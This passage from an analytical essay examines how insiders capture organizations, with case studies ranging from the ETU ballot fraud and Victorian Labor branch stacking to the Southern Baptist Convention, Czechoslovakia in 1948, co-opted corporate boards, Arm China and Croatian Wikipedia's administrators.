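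Byrne now held the office but had little power, because his opponents still controlled the council. They passed resolutions, again by eight to three, to take away his powers and put them "into commission", in the words of The Spectator's *Five Men*. When the court discussed how to run future elections, the defendants' lawyer argued against centralized voting, according to The Spectator's *And Now*. The Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, expelled the ETU in September. The Communists and their allies lost control only when members elected a new council that autumn, with accountants supervising the vote. Their opponents won nine of the eleven seats.

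Some claims about the case go further than the judgment. The judge held that the Communist Party controlled the union in 1959, but he did not find that the party had organized the fraud. He also found that the allegations about earlier elections did not establish fraud by any of the defendants. The court never confirmed the journalist Woodrow Wyatt's claim that Communists had kept control after 1948 by falsifying results.

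The losing side never agreed on what had happened. In December 1961 the Communist Party accepted that somebody must have switched the returns inside head office, and it held Haxell responsible as the official in charge. Haxell left the party. Foulkes later conceded that there had been fraud but still denied any part in it.

Graham Stevenson's *The ETU and the Communist Party*, a much later defense by a Communist union official, blames the union's unworkable rules. The judge had taken Haxell's apparent nervousness when lawyers asked where he was on December 30 as a sign of guilt, but Stevenson says Haxell was hiding an affair. This may be true, but it would not explain the surplus papers or the pattern of disqualifications. Stevenson himself writes that some people on the left used "creative methods of inflating voting figures" and justified this by saying their opponents cheated too.

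### Branch stacking in Victoria, 2017–2020

Somebody who controls an organization's membership roll may be able to win its elections without forging votes. In the Australian Labor Party, members vote in internal elections, and the number of members a faction controls can affect how many delegates it gets on party bodies. A faction can therefore gain power through what Australians call branch stacking, which means signing up people who have no interest in the party, paying their fees, and using their votes. Labor's rules forbid this indirectly by barring people from paying anyone else's membership fee, except a family member's.

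The best evidence on how this kind of capture works comes from *Operation Watts* (2022), a joint inquiry by the state of Victoria's anti-corruption commission (IBAC) and its Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the state government. The inquiry studied the Moderate Labor faction from about 2017 to 2020. The faction's dominant leader was Adem Somyurek, a state government minister. Investigators searched offices, examined more than 30 phones, computers and other devices, listened to intercepted calls, and questioned 26 witnesses in private and seven in public.

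Branch stacking takes a great deal of clerical work. Somebody has to find recruits, fill in their forms, renew their memberships every year and keep track of their votes. Volunteers rarely want to do this, and few factions can afford staff. But members of parliament have publicly paid assistants to help them serve constituents, and ministers also have advisers.

The faction recruited heavily in Melbourne's immigrant communities and paid for memberships. The extra votes helped its candidates win party selection for parliament. Once elected, they could employ assistants, and the faction's leaders strongly influenced whom they hired. The assistants spent office hours recruiting and managing more members. Each part of this arrangement helped maintain the others, as in the Soviet party's circular flow of power, but here taxpayers met much of the cost.

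IBAC and the Victorian Ombudsman found that some members of parliament felt unable to refuse when a factional leader told them to employ somebody. The faction moved its people between offices and rewarded useful recruiters with jobs for themselves or their families. More than 15 relatives of the faction's politicians and organizers held such jobs. Somyurek filled every position in his electorate office, although the staff had almost no official work to do. Some in the faction forged members' signatures and misused their access to electoral data containing personal information.

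Assistants described heavy pressure to take part. Most witnesses understood that factional work during office hours was improper, and there was compelling evidence that Somyurek bullied staff into doing it. Some feared that they would lose their jobs or end their political careers if they refused, and they had nobody they could safely complain to. Others took part willingly and regarded branch stacking as a normal part of party life. A former assistant told the inquiry, "I know that it wasn't right", and explained that the job required it.

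Somyurek and Marlene Kairouz, another minister who helped lead the faction, argued that the law allowed their assistants to do some internal party work. The investigators thought Somyurek's reading dubious but accepted that the law was unclear. Somyurek declined to respond to their draft findings because a newspaper had published parts of them, which he said made the process unfair.

The faction's leaders lost power much faster than they had gained it. IBAC opened its inquiry on June 10, 2020, after a confidential tip in May. Four days later, the television program *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations of "industrial-scale" branch stacking. Somyurek lost his ministerial posts and left the party, and by June 16 Kairouz and a third minister, Robin Scott, had also resigned from the government. Two years later, the final report concluded that two members of parliament had breached the codes of conduct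 for ministers and for members. Meanwhile, the party changed its rules and abolished the committee that had administered its membership.

The inquiry left several accusations unproved. Investigators found no evidence for newspapers' suggestion that state grants to community organizations might be paying for memberships. People in the faction did improperly try to influence grants to one Somali organization, though no minister appears to have overruled officials' advice. The investigators heard that other factions stacked branches too, but they lacked specific evidence of how far those factions misused public staff. They couldn't measure the total public staff time lost even in Somyurek's faction, because offices kept poor records. They judged that prosecutors could not establish a criminal offense, and they made no findings about breaches of party rules, which were outside their jurisdiction.

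The inquiry shows how a faction built up power, but not that it had captured the Victorian party. Somyurek's colleagues could still remove him within days of the practice being shown on national television.

### The Southern Baptist Convention after 1979

Southern Baptists who won the struggle over their denomination after 1979 call it the conservative resurgence, and those who lost call it the takeover. The campaign took place largely in the open, through elections in which tens of thousands of people voted.

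The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. It has no bishops, and each congregation governs itself, but the convention owns seminaries, mission boards and a publishing house, each supervised by a board of trustees. Every summer the churches send delegates, called messengers, to a meeting that elects the convention's president for one year. Presidents usually serve two terms.

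The president has little direct authority over the seminaries or missions. His main power is to appoint the Committee on Committees, which proposes the members of a second committee, now called the Committee on Nominations. That committee proposes the trustees. Messengers vote on both sets of names and generally accept them. This process takes two years, so a president elected in 1979 first affected the choice of trustees in 1981.

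Paul Pressler, a judge in Houston, and Paige Patterson, who ran a Bible college in Dallas, saw how a determined group could use this chain. They believed that some seminary professors no longer accepted biblical inerrancy, the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors. Conservatives had complained about this for years without changing who taught at the seminaries. Pressler and Patterson calculated that if their side won the presidency for about ten years in a row, it could fill most of the trustees' seats. They traveled around the country urging sympathetic churches to send as many messengers as the rules allowed.

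Their candidate, the Memphis pastor Adrian Rogers, won in 1979 with just over 51 percent of the vote. Conservatives won every presidential election for the next decade, and their presidents used the appointments to favor inerrantists. Their opponents, who called themselves moderates, organized too. More than 45,000 messengers came to Dallas in 1985, where the conservative president, Charles Stanley, won a second term with about 55 percent. The moderates came closest in 1988, when Jerry Vines beat their candidate with less than 51 percent.

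Trustees typically served two terms of four or five years, so roughly a tenth of the seats became vacant each year. At that rate, the appointment arithmetic gives a group that starts with a tenth of the seats and fills nine in ten vacancies a majority in its seventh year, which would be 1987 if one counts from 1981. The boards did change at about that time:

| Board | Conservative majority by about | What followed |
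|---|---|---|
| Home Mission Board | 1987 | A conservative became its president that year |
| Southeastern Seminary, North Carolina | 1987 | The seminary's president and dean resigned |
| Southern Seminary, Kentucky | 1990 | Albert Mohler, a conservative, became president in 1993 |

These dates are approximate because trustees had no official party labels, and a majority became visible only when it won a disputed vote. Replacing the people who ran the institutions took even longer. The trustees of Southwestern Seminary in Texas, for example, did not dismiss its moderate president until 1994.

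Conservatives said they had returned the seminaries to the people who paid for them. They argued that professors and administrators had drifted from what most Baptists believed, and that winning elections was the proper way to correct this. Moderates replied that most of them were conservative in their beliefs too, and that the real issue was power. They accused a small group of frightening the churches with exaggerated stories about professors, and of using a presidency that had once represented everyone to exclude anybody outside the group.

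The change does fairly well on the test of whether members could still reverse it under the rules. The annual meeting took place whether or not the president wanted it. Rivals could stand and campaign, the messengers voted by ballot, and the close result in 1988 showed that the winners could lose. The slow chain of appointments predated Pressler and Patterson and had protected the earlier leadership from sudden changes for decades.

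Members had few ways to challenge the appointments themselves. In 1985 a messenger tried to replace the whole list of names for the nominating committee, but Stanley, who was chairing the meeting, ruled this out of order. Some Baptists sued, but the federal courts declined to decide a dispute inside a church. Members who disliked the new trustees therefore had to win several presidential elections in a row, and any change would take most of a decade to reach the boards. They also had to follow events from a distance, and in July 1990 the convention's executive committee dismissed the two senior editors of its news service, whom conservatives accused of bias.

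Moderates in the Southern Baptist Convention lost the presidency again in 1990 by a wide margin, and many then stopped contesting it. Some formed the Cooperative Baptist Fellowship in 1991. Moderates still had the right to vote, but their departure made the conservative majority safer.

"Resurgence" is a fair name because the group won repeated majorities. Its method was also a takeover, since its disciplined members aimed for the posts that controlled other posts. This was mostly a legitimate change of control by the test of reversibility, though the 1985 ruling is the strongest evidence against that view.

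### Czechoslovakia, 1945–48

In Czechoslovakia, the Communists gained control of the police before they took over the state. After the German occupation ended in 1945, a coalition called the National Front governed the country. Only its member parties could operate, so there was no parliamentary opposition. In the May 1946 election, the Communists won 38 percent of the vote, more than any other party, and their leader, Klement Gottwald, became prime minister. They still needed other parties for a majority in the cabinet. The president, Edvard Beneš, who was not a Communist, appointed ministers and accepted their resignations.

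The Communists had held the Interior Ministry since April 1945, and their minister, Václav Nosek, controlled appointments in the police and the security service. He had unusually many posts to fill because the new government was rebuilding the police after the occupation. Other ministers could object in cabinet, but Nosek decided who commanded each station and who investigated whom.

By late 1947 these appointments were affecting politics directly. The security service announced that it had uncovered a conspiracy in Slovakia, and the Communists used the accusation to end the rival Democratic Party's majority in the Slovak regional government. In September, three non-Communist ministers received bombs by post, which killed no one. Investigators from the Justice Ministry, which had a non-Communist minister, traced the bombs to local Communists, while Nosek's police showed little interest in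 that lead.

The final crisis began in February 1948, when Nosek's ministry moved to replace eight non-Communist police commanders in Prague. On February 13 a majority of the cabinet instructed Nosek to stop. He did not comply, and Gottwald protected him. The cabinet had the formal authority to give the order but no police of its own to enforce it.

On February 20, twelve ministers from three parties resigned in protest. They expected Beneš to refuse their resignations or call an early election, in which they thought the Communists would lose ground. They seriously miscalculated, because the Social Democrats and two ministers without a party stayed, leaving more than half the cabinet in office. Gottwald could claim that the government still existed and only needed new members. The ministers who resigned had also made no preparations to bring their supporters into the streets.

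The Communists had made such preparations. Gottwald addressed a huge crowd in Prague's Old Town Square the next day. The party set up "action committees" that took over ministries, newspapers and other organizations, often by barring opponents from the building. On February 24, millions of workers joined a one-hour general strike, and the party armed a workers' militia. The police guarded important buildings and broke up a march by students who supported Beneš. The army stayed out of it. The defense minister, Ludvík Svoboda, belonged to no party but sympathized with the Communists.

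The Soviet Union's contribution is harder to measure. It had withdrawn its troops from Czechoslovakia in late 1945, and none returned during the crisis. But a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, arrived in Prague on February 19, officially to discuss grain deliveries. Czechoslovak leaders also remembered that Stalin had made them withdraw from talks on the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe, the previous summer. Beneš had reason to fear that resistance would lead to civil war and then Soviet intervention, and he had little hope of Western help.

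On February 25, after a five-day crisis, Beneš accepted the resignations and appointed the ministers Gottwald proposed. The Communists now controlled the state, less than three years after taking over the Interior Ministry. Parliament approved the new government in March. In May voters could choose only a single list of approved candidates or a blank ballot, and Beneš resigned in June. The Communists ruled until 1989.

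Communists afterward celebrated "Victorious February" and stressed that it was constitutional, since the ministers had chosen to resign and the president had signed the new appointments. The defeated politicians, many of whom fled abroad, called it a coup. The Communist account is accurate about the legal formalities but omits the armed militia and the police in the streets. Events up to February 20 fit the pattern of capture from inside, since Nosek used the lawful powers of his office to build a force loyal to his party. The threat of that force then made the last five days much like a coup.

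It's hard to say which factor was decisive. Control of the police made the cabinet's order unenforceable, but Gottwald still needed new ministers, and the resignations gave him the vacancies. The strike and the militia put pressure on Beneš to fill them quickly. Fear of the Soviet Union made holding out look more dangerous, perhaps even without an explicit threat.

### Speed, secrecy and outside support

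| Case | Time taken | What other members could see | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical Trades Union | About three months for the fraud | Very little until the trial | The court did not find that the Communist Party organized it |
| Victorian Labor | At least 2017 to 2020 | An open secret among many insiders | Publicly funded staff |
| Southern Baptists | 8 to 11 years to win majorities on the boards | Nearly everything | Little |
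| Czechoslovakia | Under three years, ending in a five-day crisis | Ministers saw the police appointments and objected | Soviet backing |

The Baptist conservatives ran the slowest and most open of these campaigns. They could announce what they wanted because they kept winning votes, and publicity helped them bring more messengers to the meetings. Haxell's allies needed secrecy because most of the voters had chosen Byrne. Somyurek's faction was only partly secret. Many people in the party knew about branch stacking, but the faction's leaders could not keep their positions once people outside the party paid attention.

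Openness did not protect the Czechoslovak cabinet. The ministers understood what Nosek was doing and voted against it while they still had a majority, but they had no way to make him obey. In the union, Byrne's supporters could turn to a court that Haxell didn't control. Members of an organization therefore need a way to act on what they see, and that can depend on somebody outside it.

These four cases can't show how often such attempts work. People know about the Baptists and the Czechoslovak Communists because they succeeded, and about the union and the Victorian faction because investigators exposed them. A rigged count that nobody noticed would not be among the known cases. Failures get less attention even when they are well documented. In Finland, as in Czechoslovakia, a Communist ran the Interior Ministry, in his case from 1945, and party members were in charge of the security police.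 Parliament voted against him in May 1948, the president dismissed him, and the country remained a democracy.

Courts and inquiries look for particular kinds of wrongdoing. The judge in the ETU case had to decide whether people had cheated, so he wrote much more in his findings about ballot envelopes than about the preceding years of lawful influence. Someone who captures an organization without breaking its rules may never give investigators a reason to examine its records.

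## Statistical studies of boards and governments

Researchers with enough data can include in their studies the many organizations that courts and inquiries don't examine because nobody has complained. They have done this most thoroughly for large American companies.

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. Shareholders usually vote on a single list of candidates and almost always approve it, so a chief executive who influences the list helps to choose his own supervisors. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) quotes the investor Carl Icahn, who complained that directors were "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching". A director chosen this way may feel grateful to the chief executive, share his views, or dislike challenging him. Any of these would make the board slower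 to dismiss him, giving him more time to influence the next appointments.

### Who picks the directors

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied which directors companies appointed when the chief executive had a formal part in the choice. They counted him as involved if he sat on the board's nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Their sample covered 766 appointments of outside directors that Fortune 500 companies announced between 1994 and 1996 (Yermack, 2002, *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*).

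Companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones. A gray director comes from outside the management but has a conflict of interest, such as a consulting contract with the company or a relative among its managers. About one in six of the new outside directors were gray. When a company appointed an independent director, its share price reacted less favorably if the chief executive had been involved in the choice. Investors may have suspected that some of these directors were not really independent.

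The comparison doesn't prove that the chief executive's involvement caused the gray appointments. A founder who runs his company, for example, might sit on the nominating committee and also have several business partners on the board. The share-price result is somewhat stronger evidence, because it compares directors with the same formal status, but investors might also have been reacting to other differences between the companies.

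In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ adopted rules requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent nominating committee. Coles and colleagues found that the share of companies with an involved chief executive, by the 1999 definition, fell from about 54 percent in 1998 to 1.9 percent in 2010.

Chief executives could still suggest names. Since 2003, American companies have had to disclose who recommended each new independent director. In *Searching for Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) searched for these disclosures for 20,746 directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, and found them for only 5,590. Search firms had recommended 42 percent of those 5,590, sitting independent directors 29 percent, and the chief executive or another executive 20 percent. Chief executives' candidates were more common at companies where the chief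 executive also chaired the board. Shareholders later voted against these candidates more often than against other directors, which Ferri and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had sided with management.

The true share of candidates recommended by executives is probably above 20 percent, because companies seem less willing to disclose a recommendation that came from the chief executive. Search firms also recommend candidates who are connected to the chief executive. About 26 percent of the search firms' candidates had a direct connection to somebody on the board, and in 70 percent of those cases, or about 18 percent of all the search firms' candidates, it was to the chief executive.

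### Co-opted directors

Coles and colleagues used a simpler measure of co-option that doesn't depend on disclosure, the proportion of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Their data run from 1996 to 2010 and cover about 1,500 of the largest listed American companies at any one time. On the average board, 47 percent of directors were co-opted, although 69 percent were independent in the conventional sense.

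They then asked whether companies behaved differently as co-option rose. They mainly compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the results. The table gives the estimated effect of raising co-option by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a board of ten.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Check using the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly poor share returns predict the chief executive's early departure | Almost two-thirds weaker | Same direction, weaker evidence |
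| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Same direction, strong evidence |
| How much his wealth depends on the share price | 12% lower, but not statistically significant | No clear effect |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | 3% higher | No clear effect |

The check in the last column addresses the possibility that something else, such as a crisis or a run of success, might change both the board and the chief executive's pay. The 2002 rules forced companies without an independent majority to change their boards, whatever else was happening to them. Most added new directors, which raised co-option because the newcomers had arrived after the chief executive. Coles and colleagues compared these companies with those that already complied, and tried to separate the effect of co-option from that of the other reforms made at the time. The result for pay held up best in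 this check.

Early departures depended less on the share price when boards were more co-opted, but this does not show that executives with such boards kept their jobs more often. In the same regression, higher co-option goes with a higher chance of early departure at any realistic share return. Timing may partly explain this, since co-option tends to be highest just before an executive leaves and drops to almost nothing when a successor arrives. The measure of dismissal is also crude. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. Such departures happened in only 2.5 percent of company-years. According to *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of later work, Chen and colleagues did find in 2019 that co-opted directors made dismissal less likely.

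Conventional independence made little difference to most of these outcomes. Formally independent directors who had joined after the chief executive were associated with the same weak supervision as the co-opted group as a whole. Boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive paid him less and tied his departure more closely to performance. As a chief executive's tenure lengthens, the proportion of independent directors stays at around 69 percent but a growing share of them joined after him, a change that shareholders who check only the official figure would not notice.

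Long tenure could make a chief executive powerful whoever sits on the board. To test whether this explained their results, Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that tenure could predict, and found similar results with what remained. They also found no sign that new directors were lenient merely because they lacked experience.

A larger weakness is that the measure counts everyone who joined after the chief executive, including people he opposed. Directors added in 2002 count as co-opted, although the same reforms were reducing his control over nominations. If many co-opted directors owe him nothing, the effect of choosing loyal ones could be larger than these averages suggest. The averages could also partly reflect something other than loyalty, such as a shared view of the company's strategy among directors who joined under him.

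### Appointments and fraud

In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), Khanna, Kim and Lu studied whether executives who had appointed the people around them were more likely to break the law. Their sample covered 2,736 companies from 1996 to 2006, or 17,797 company-years. They found 309 cases in which the authorities or private plaintiffs named the chief executive in a fraud action. Those cases covered 873 company-years, about 5 percent of the sample.

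One study of corporate fraud measured what share of the board and of the top four other executives had been appointed during the chief executive's tenure. Higher shares were associated with a higher likelihood of fraud and a lower likelihood of detection. When fraud occurred, chief executives with more of these appointees avoided detection for longer and were less likely to lose their jobs once it was discovered. Fewer people were charged in these cases, which suggests that fraud was easier to organize with appointees.

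Researchers can observe only detected frauds. If chief executives with loyal colleagues hide fraud better, a simple count will make them look more honest than they are. Khanna and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of being caught. This helps only if the model's assumptions about the two processes are right, and there is no full list of undetected frauds to check them against.

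Chief executives who plan a fraud might appoint friends to prepare for it. Khanna, Kim and Lu report in their summary *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014) that they addressed this problem by using deaths among chief executives, other executives and directors. A director's death creates a vacancy for reasons that usually have nothing to do with fraud, and the chief executive can then influence who fills it. They also used the remoteness of a company's headquarters, which is less convincing because regulators and journalists may pay less attention to remote companies. The association between appointments and fraud held in these tests.

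Old school, work and club ties between the chief executive and his colleagues had no significant effect on fraud. People who appoint one another often have such ties, so if friendship or similar backgrounds explained the effect of appointments on fraud, these ties should have mattered too. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel more loyalty to someone who gave them a job than to someone who attended the same college. Of the safeguards they examined, only an independent audit committee reduced the effect of appointments. That committee oversees the accounts, so it may give directors a source of information that the chief executive doesn't fully control.

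### Whether success comes first

Co-option can also reflect success, since a good chief executive tends to outlast the directors who hired him. His performance may explain his higher pay and lower risk of dismissal, even if he has not captured the board.

In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary used records of American companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer he stayed. Independence fell faster after superior performance. This is what one would expect if a successful chief executive can bargain for a friendlier board. But a board that rewards past success by giving up supervision may regret it when performance worsens, so a good record at the start doesn't rule out capture later.

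Some shareholders may want a board that is slow to dismiss its chief executive, because one who fears losing his job after a bad year may avoid research that takes ten years to pay off. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted boards with more innovation, mainly through the co-opted directors who are formally independent. Like the earlier study, it finds that the chief executive's pay and job security depend less on performance under these boards, but it interprets this as useful protection for someone taking long-term risks. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that co-option raised the market value of companies that depended heavily on specialized knowledge, but they didn't publish those results in detail.

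Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link co-opted boards to rules that make it harder for an outside buyer to take over the company. They also report higher executive pay and poorer financial results. A takeover is one of the few ways to replace a whole board quickly, so directors who protect a chief executive against one also make it harder for shareholders to undo his control of the board.

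The argument about success therefore weakens the case that co-option is generally bad for companies. It is a weaker objection to the claim that appointments affect supervision, because both sides report that pay and dismissal depend less on performance at companies with co-opted boards. The two sides mostly disagree about whether shareholders gain from co-option.

### Arm China, 2020–22

The company studies assume that a chief executive leaves when the board dismisses him. The board of Arm China, a joint venture that licensed the British company Arm's chip designs in China, voted to remove chief executive Allen Wu in June 2020, but he stayed for almost two years.

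Arm, owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, held slightly less than half of the joint venture, and a group of mainly Chinese investors held the rest. Wu was chairman and chief executive. The board voted seven to one to dismiss him over conflicts of interest that it said he had failed to disclose, including an investment fund he had set up. Wu denied wrongdoing, and the joint venture announced that he was still in charge.

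Wu could stay because he was the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal. Every Chinese company has a legal representative, who can act in its name, and a seal, which banks, courts and government offices generally accept as proof that a document comes from the company. The board needed company paperwork to register a replacement, and Wu would not stamp it. He continued to run the offices and staff while the dispute went through the courts.

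The deadlock ended in April 2022, when Shenzhen authorities registered Liu Renchen as the new legal representative. Liu and Eric Chen took over as joint chief executives. Wu contested the change but lost control of the company.

A statistical study of Arm China's board would have missed the source of Wu's power. He had hardly any support among the directors but didn't need it, because the board couldn't put its decision to remove him into effect without the seal and the registration. The Czechoslovak cabinet had a similar problem with its interior minister in 1948. Wu was weaker than the minister in one respect, because a public authority outside the company could change the register. Wu's case shows that a majority on the board may not be enough to remove someone who controls the company's documents, though one case can't show how often this happens.

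### How dictators lose office

The broadest data on insiders in government are about how authoritarian leaders fell. In the 2009 article that presents his model of dictators and their allies, Milan Svolik counted 303 leaders since the Second World War who lost office by nonconstitutional means and whose manner of removal he could establish.

| How they lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
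| Removal by insiders, usually called a coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders were other members of the government, soldiers or members of the security services. Dictators in this group therefore had much more to fear from people inside the regime than from crowds in the street, and had a strong reason to care who held senior posts.

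The finding that insiders overthrew two-thirds of dictators applies only to the 303 leaders Svolik counted. He left out leaders who died naturally in office and those who left through a constitutional process, such as an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body. Stalin is excluded because he died in power in 1953. Nikita Khrushchev is excluded because the party's Central Committee removed him in 1964, although his colleagues had plotted against him for months. The count therefore omits many leaders who secured their position completely, as well as those whose colleagues used the rules to remove them.

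The figure also measures danger from regime insiders in general, whatever methods they used. An army officer who surrounds the palace with tanks and a minister who has spent years placing allies in the police would both count as insiders. The figure therefore doesn't show how many insiders had gained their power through appointments, records or procedure.

### Patrons and promotion in China

China offers better data on appointments because its Communist Party still approves candidates for senior posts, as the Soviet party did, and publishes a good deal about officials' careers. Researchers have used this information to test whether officials with ties to top leaders rise faster than others. This matters because leaders can hardly build a following through appointments if they can't promote their own people.

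*Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), an influential early study by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, examined Chinese provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. It found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. On this view, the party used its control over careers to make officials compete for economic growth.

Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disagreed in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), finding no evidence that economic growth improved an official's rank at any of the party congresses from 1982 to 2002. Ties to top leaders through birthplace, education or work did help, as did more education and success in collecting provincial revenue. They studied the Central Committee members chosen at these congresses, including alternates, who can attend but not vote. The party lists alternates by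 the number of votes they received, which gives a partial ranking of people who would otherwise look equal. They combined this with the ranks of full members and estimated the positions they couldn't observe.

*Political Selection in China* (2015), by Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, offers a way to reconcile the two findings. They studied provincial party secretaries and governors, counting an official as connected if he had previously worked in the same organization, at the same time, as one of the country's top leaders. Growth improved the promotion prospects of connected officials more than those of unconnected ones. Jia and her colleagues suggest that a leader can safely promote an able official if an existing tie makes the official loyal. This would ease the trade-off between ability and loyalty in Egorov and Sonin's model, at least for rulers with enough able acquaintances.

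Not all ties seem to help. In *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (2020), Raymond Fisman, Jing Shi, Yongxiang Wang and Weixing Wu found that candidates who shared a hometown or college with a sitting Politburo member were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to join the Politburo, for each kind of tie. A leading university may produce both many Politburo members and many strong candidates, so its graduates will often have a tie to someone in power and will often win promotion, even if the tie does nothing for them. Fisman and his colleagues removed this advantage by comparing candidates from the same hometown or college. They suggest that members of one faction may compete for the same places.

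The studies' findings differ partly because they cover different promotions. A provincial governor hoping for a post in Beijing may be useful to his patron, while a colleague about to enter the Politburo could become the patron's rival. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) that economic performance counted for more at the lower levels of government than at the top. The kind of tie probably matters too. A leader knows whether a former colleague is competent and discreet, but may know almost nothing about a stranger born in the same city.

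This also makes it hard to say why workplace ties help. The patron may be rewarding loyalty, or he may have better information about people he has worked with, and either would produce the same promotions. Ability could also explain the original tie, if the patron noticed a talented junior official and arranged to work with him.

### What appointees do with their posts

The company studies provide the better evidence on what happens after an appointment. They strongly suggest that appointees behave differently from the people they replace, at least in large American companies, but the typical effects are much smaller than capture. A chief executive whose pay rises by 7 percent hasn't taken control of the company, and most chief executives who appointed their colleagues were never accused of fraud.

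The Chinese studies show who gets promoted, but not whether the promoted officials later protect their patrons. An official who rises through a connection may need his patron less with each promotion, and Svolik's figures show that senior colleagues can be dangerous. Historians have the same difficulty with Stalin's provincial secretaries.

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare appointees' votes when their patron's job is at stake with those of colleagues who have the same interests but owe him nothing. Company boards keep most of those votes private, and the Chinese Communist Party rarely reveals how its leaders voted. Vacancies caused by sudden deaths can help show whether an appointment changes what an organization does, but not whether the new member acted out of gratitude, fear or agreement. That motive would affect how long a leader could rely on him.

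## Online communities and software projects with complete records

Wikipedia's volunteer editors mostly vote in public, while company directors and Chinese party leaders cast their most important votes in private. Anyone can still read Wikipedia's old elections and arguments. The site also logs every block, so a researcher can check whether an administrator blocked a critic before or after a disputed election. Open-source software projects keep a similar history of every change, and many publish their mailing lists too. These records omit private chats, and they identify accounts rather than people, so one person can appear under several accounts.

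### Who holds power on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. Each writes most of its own rules and chooses its own leaders. Editors usually elect administrators in a public vote, and then a bureaucrat gives the winner administrator powers.

| Role | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Administrator | Blocks accounts, deletes pages and locks pages against editing |
| Bureaucrat | Grants administrator powers and, on some editions, removes them |
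| Checkuser | Sees technical data, such as internet addresses, that can show when one person is using several accounts |
| Steward | Holds special powers across all editions, after an election open to all of them |

On Wikipedia, a blocked editor can't vote in elections for administrators. Administrators can therefore influence who votes in the next election by blocking editors, and the remaining voters can elect more administrators with the same power. The circular flow of power, which ran through appointed officials in the Soviet party, can run through the electorate on Wikipedia.

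### Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions split off from a shared Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia in 2002 and 2003, although their readers can mostly understand all four. Between 2005 and 2007 the founders of the Croatian edition became much less active, and a second group of administrators took over. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed editors who remembered the change. One, a founder of the Serbian edition, said that for a time a single member of the new group was practically the only active bureaucrat on Croatian Wikipedia.

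A steward said that another leading member gave administrator posts to friends and installed two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to defend against an accusation. The group then controlled promotions and the main means of detecting fake accounts. Its members agreed on positions in private chats before presenting them to the rest of the community, much as Trotsky complained that Stalin's allies did before Politburo meetings.

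The edition had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could block people for almost any reason. One editor recalled that an administrator had used a rule against hate speech to block somebody who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another, who edited on gay rights and similar subjects, said that administrators watched those edits and kept deleting them over points of language or style. Many editors left. The group also used sockpuppets, fake accounts that pose as separate people, in elections for administrators.

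An invented example shows how these methods work together. Suppose 40 editors vote regularly and 15 of them support the administrators. The administrators block five of the 25 opponents, and eight more leave in disgust. The 15 supporters now face 12 opponents, so they have a majority without persuading anyone. If they also voted through six sockpuppet accounts, the count would be 21 to 12. The rowing-club secretary had less power than these administrators, because he or she could remove only members who were behind with their subscriptions.

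It may be possible to work out from Croatian Wikipedia's logs how many votes the blocks and sockpuppets changed, but Kharazian and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and didn't count them. Their account of the sequence of events therefore depends a good deal on memory, even though the site kept an unusually full record.

Readers got a distorted encyclopedia. From 2017 to 2020, for example, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

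### How outsiders removed the group

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that editors had been complaining since about 2007 and newspapers since 2010. In 2013 the complaints reached Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers discuss matters that concern all the editions, but the administrators kept their posts for another seven years. Outsiders could read everything they did, but each edition was supposed to govern itself, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, rarely interfered.

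In 2020 volunteers opened another discussion on Meta-Wiki, and this one ended in November with a global ban on Kubura, whom Smallbones describes as the group's leader. Blablubbs, an editor who took part, said Kubura had an "army of socks" (sockpuppet accounts). By the end of the year, many of the other administrators had lost their powers too. Kharazian and colleagues give volunteers most of the credit.

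The Foundation then commissioned an assessment from an outside expert, a native speaker who remained anonymous, and published it in June 2021. The expert found that the group had been in control from 2011 to 2020 and seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The expert called the episode "project capture" and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The expert also criticized Meta-Wiki's discussion system, which had failed for years to correct the problem.

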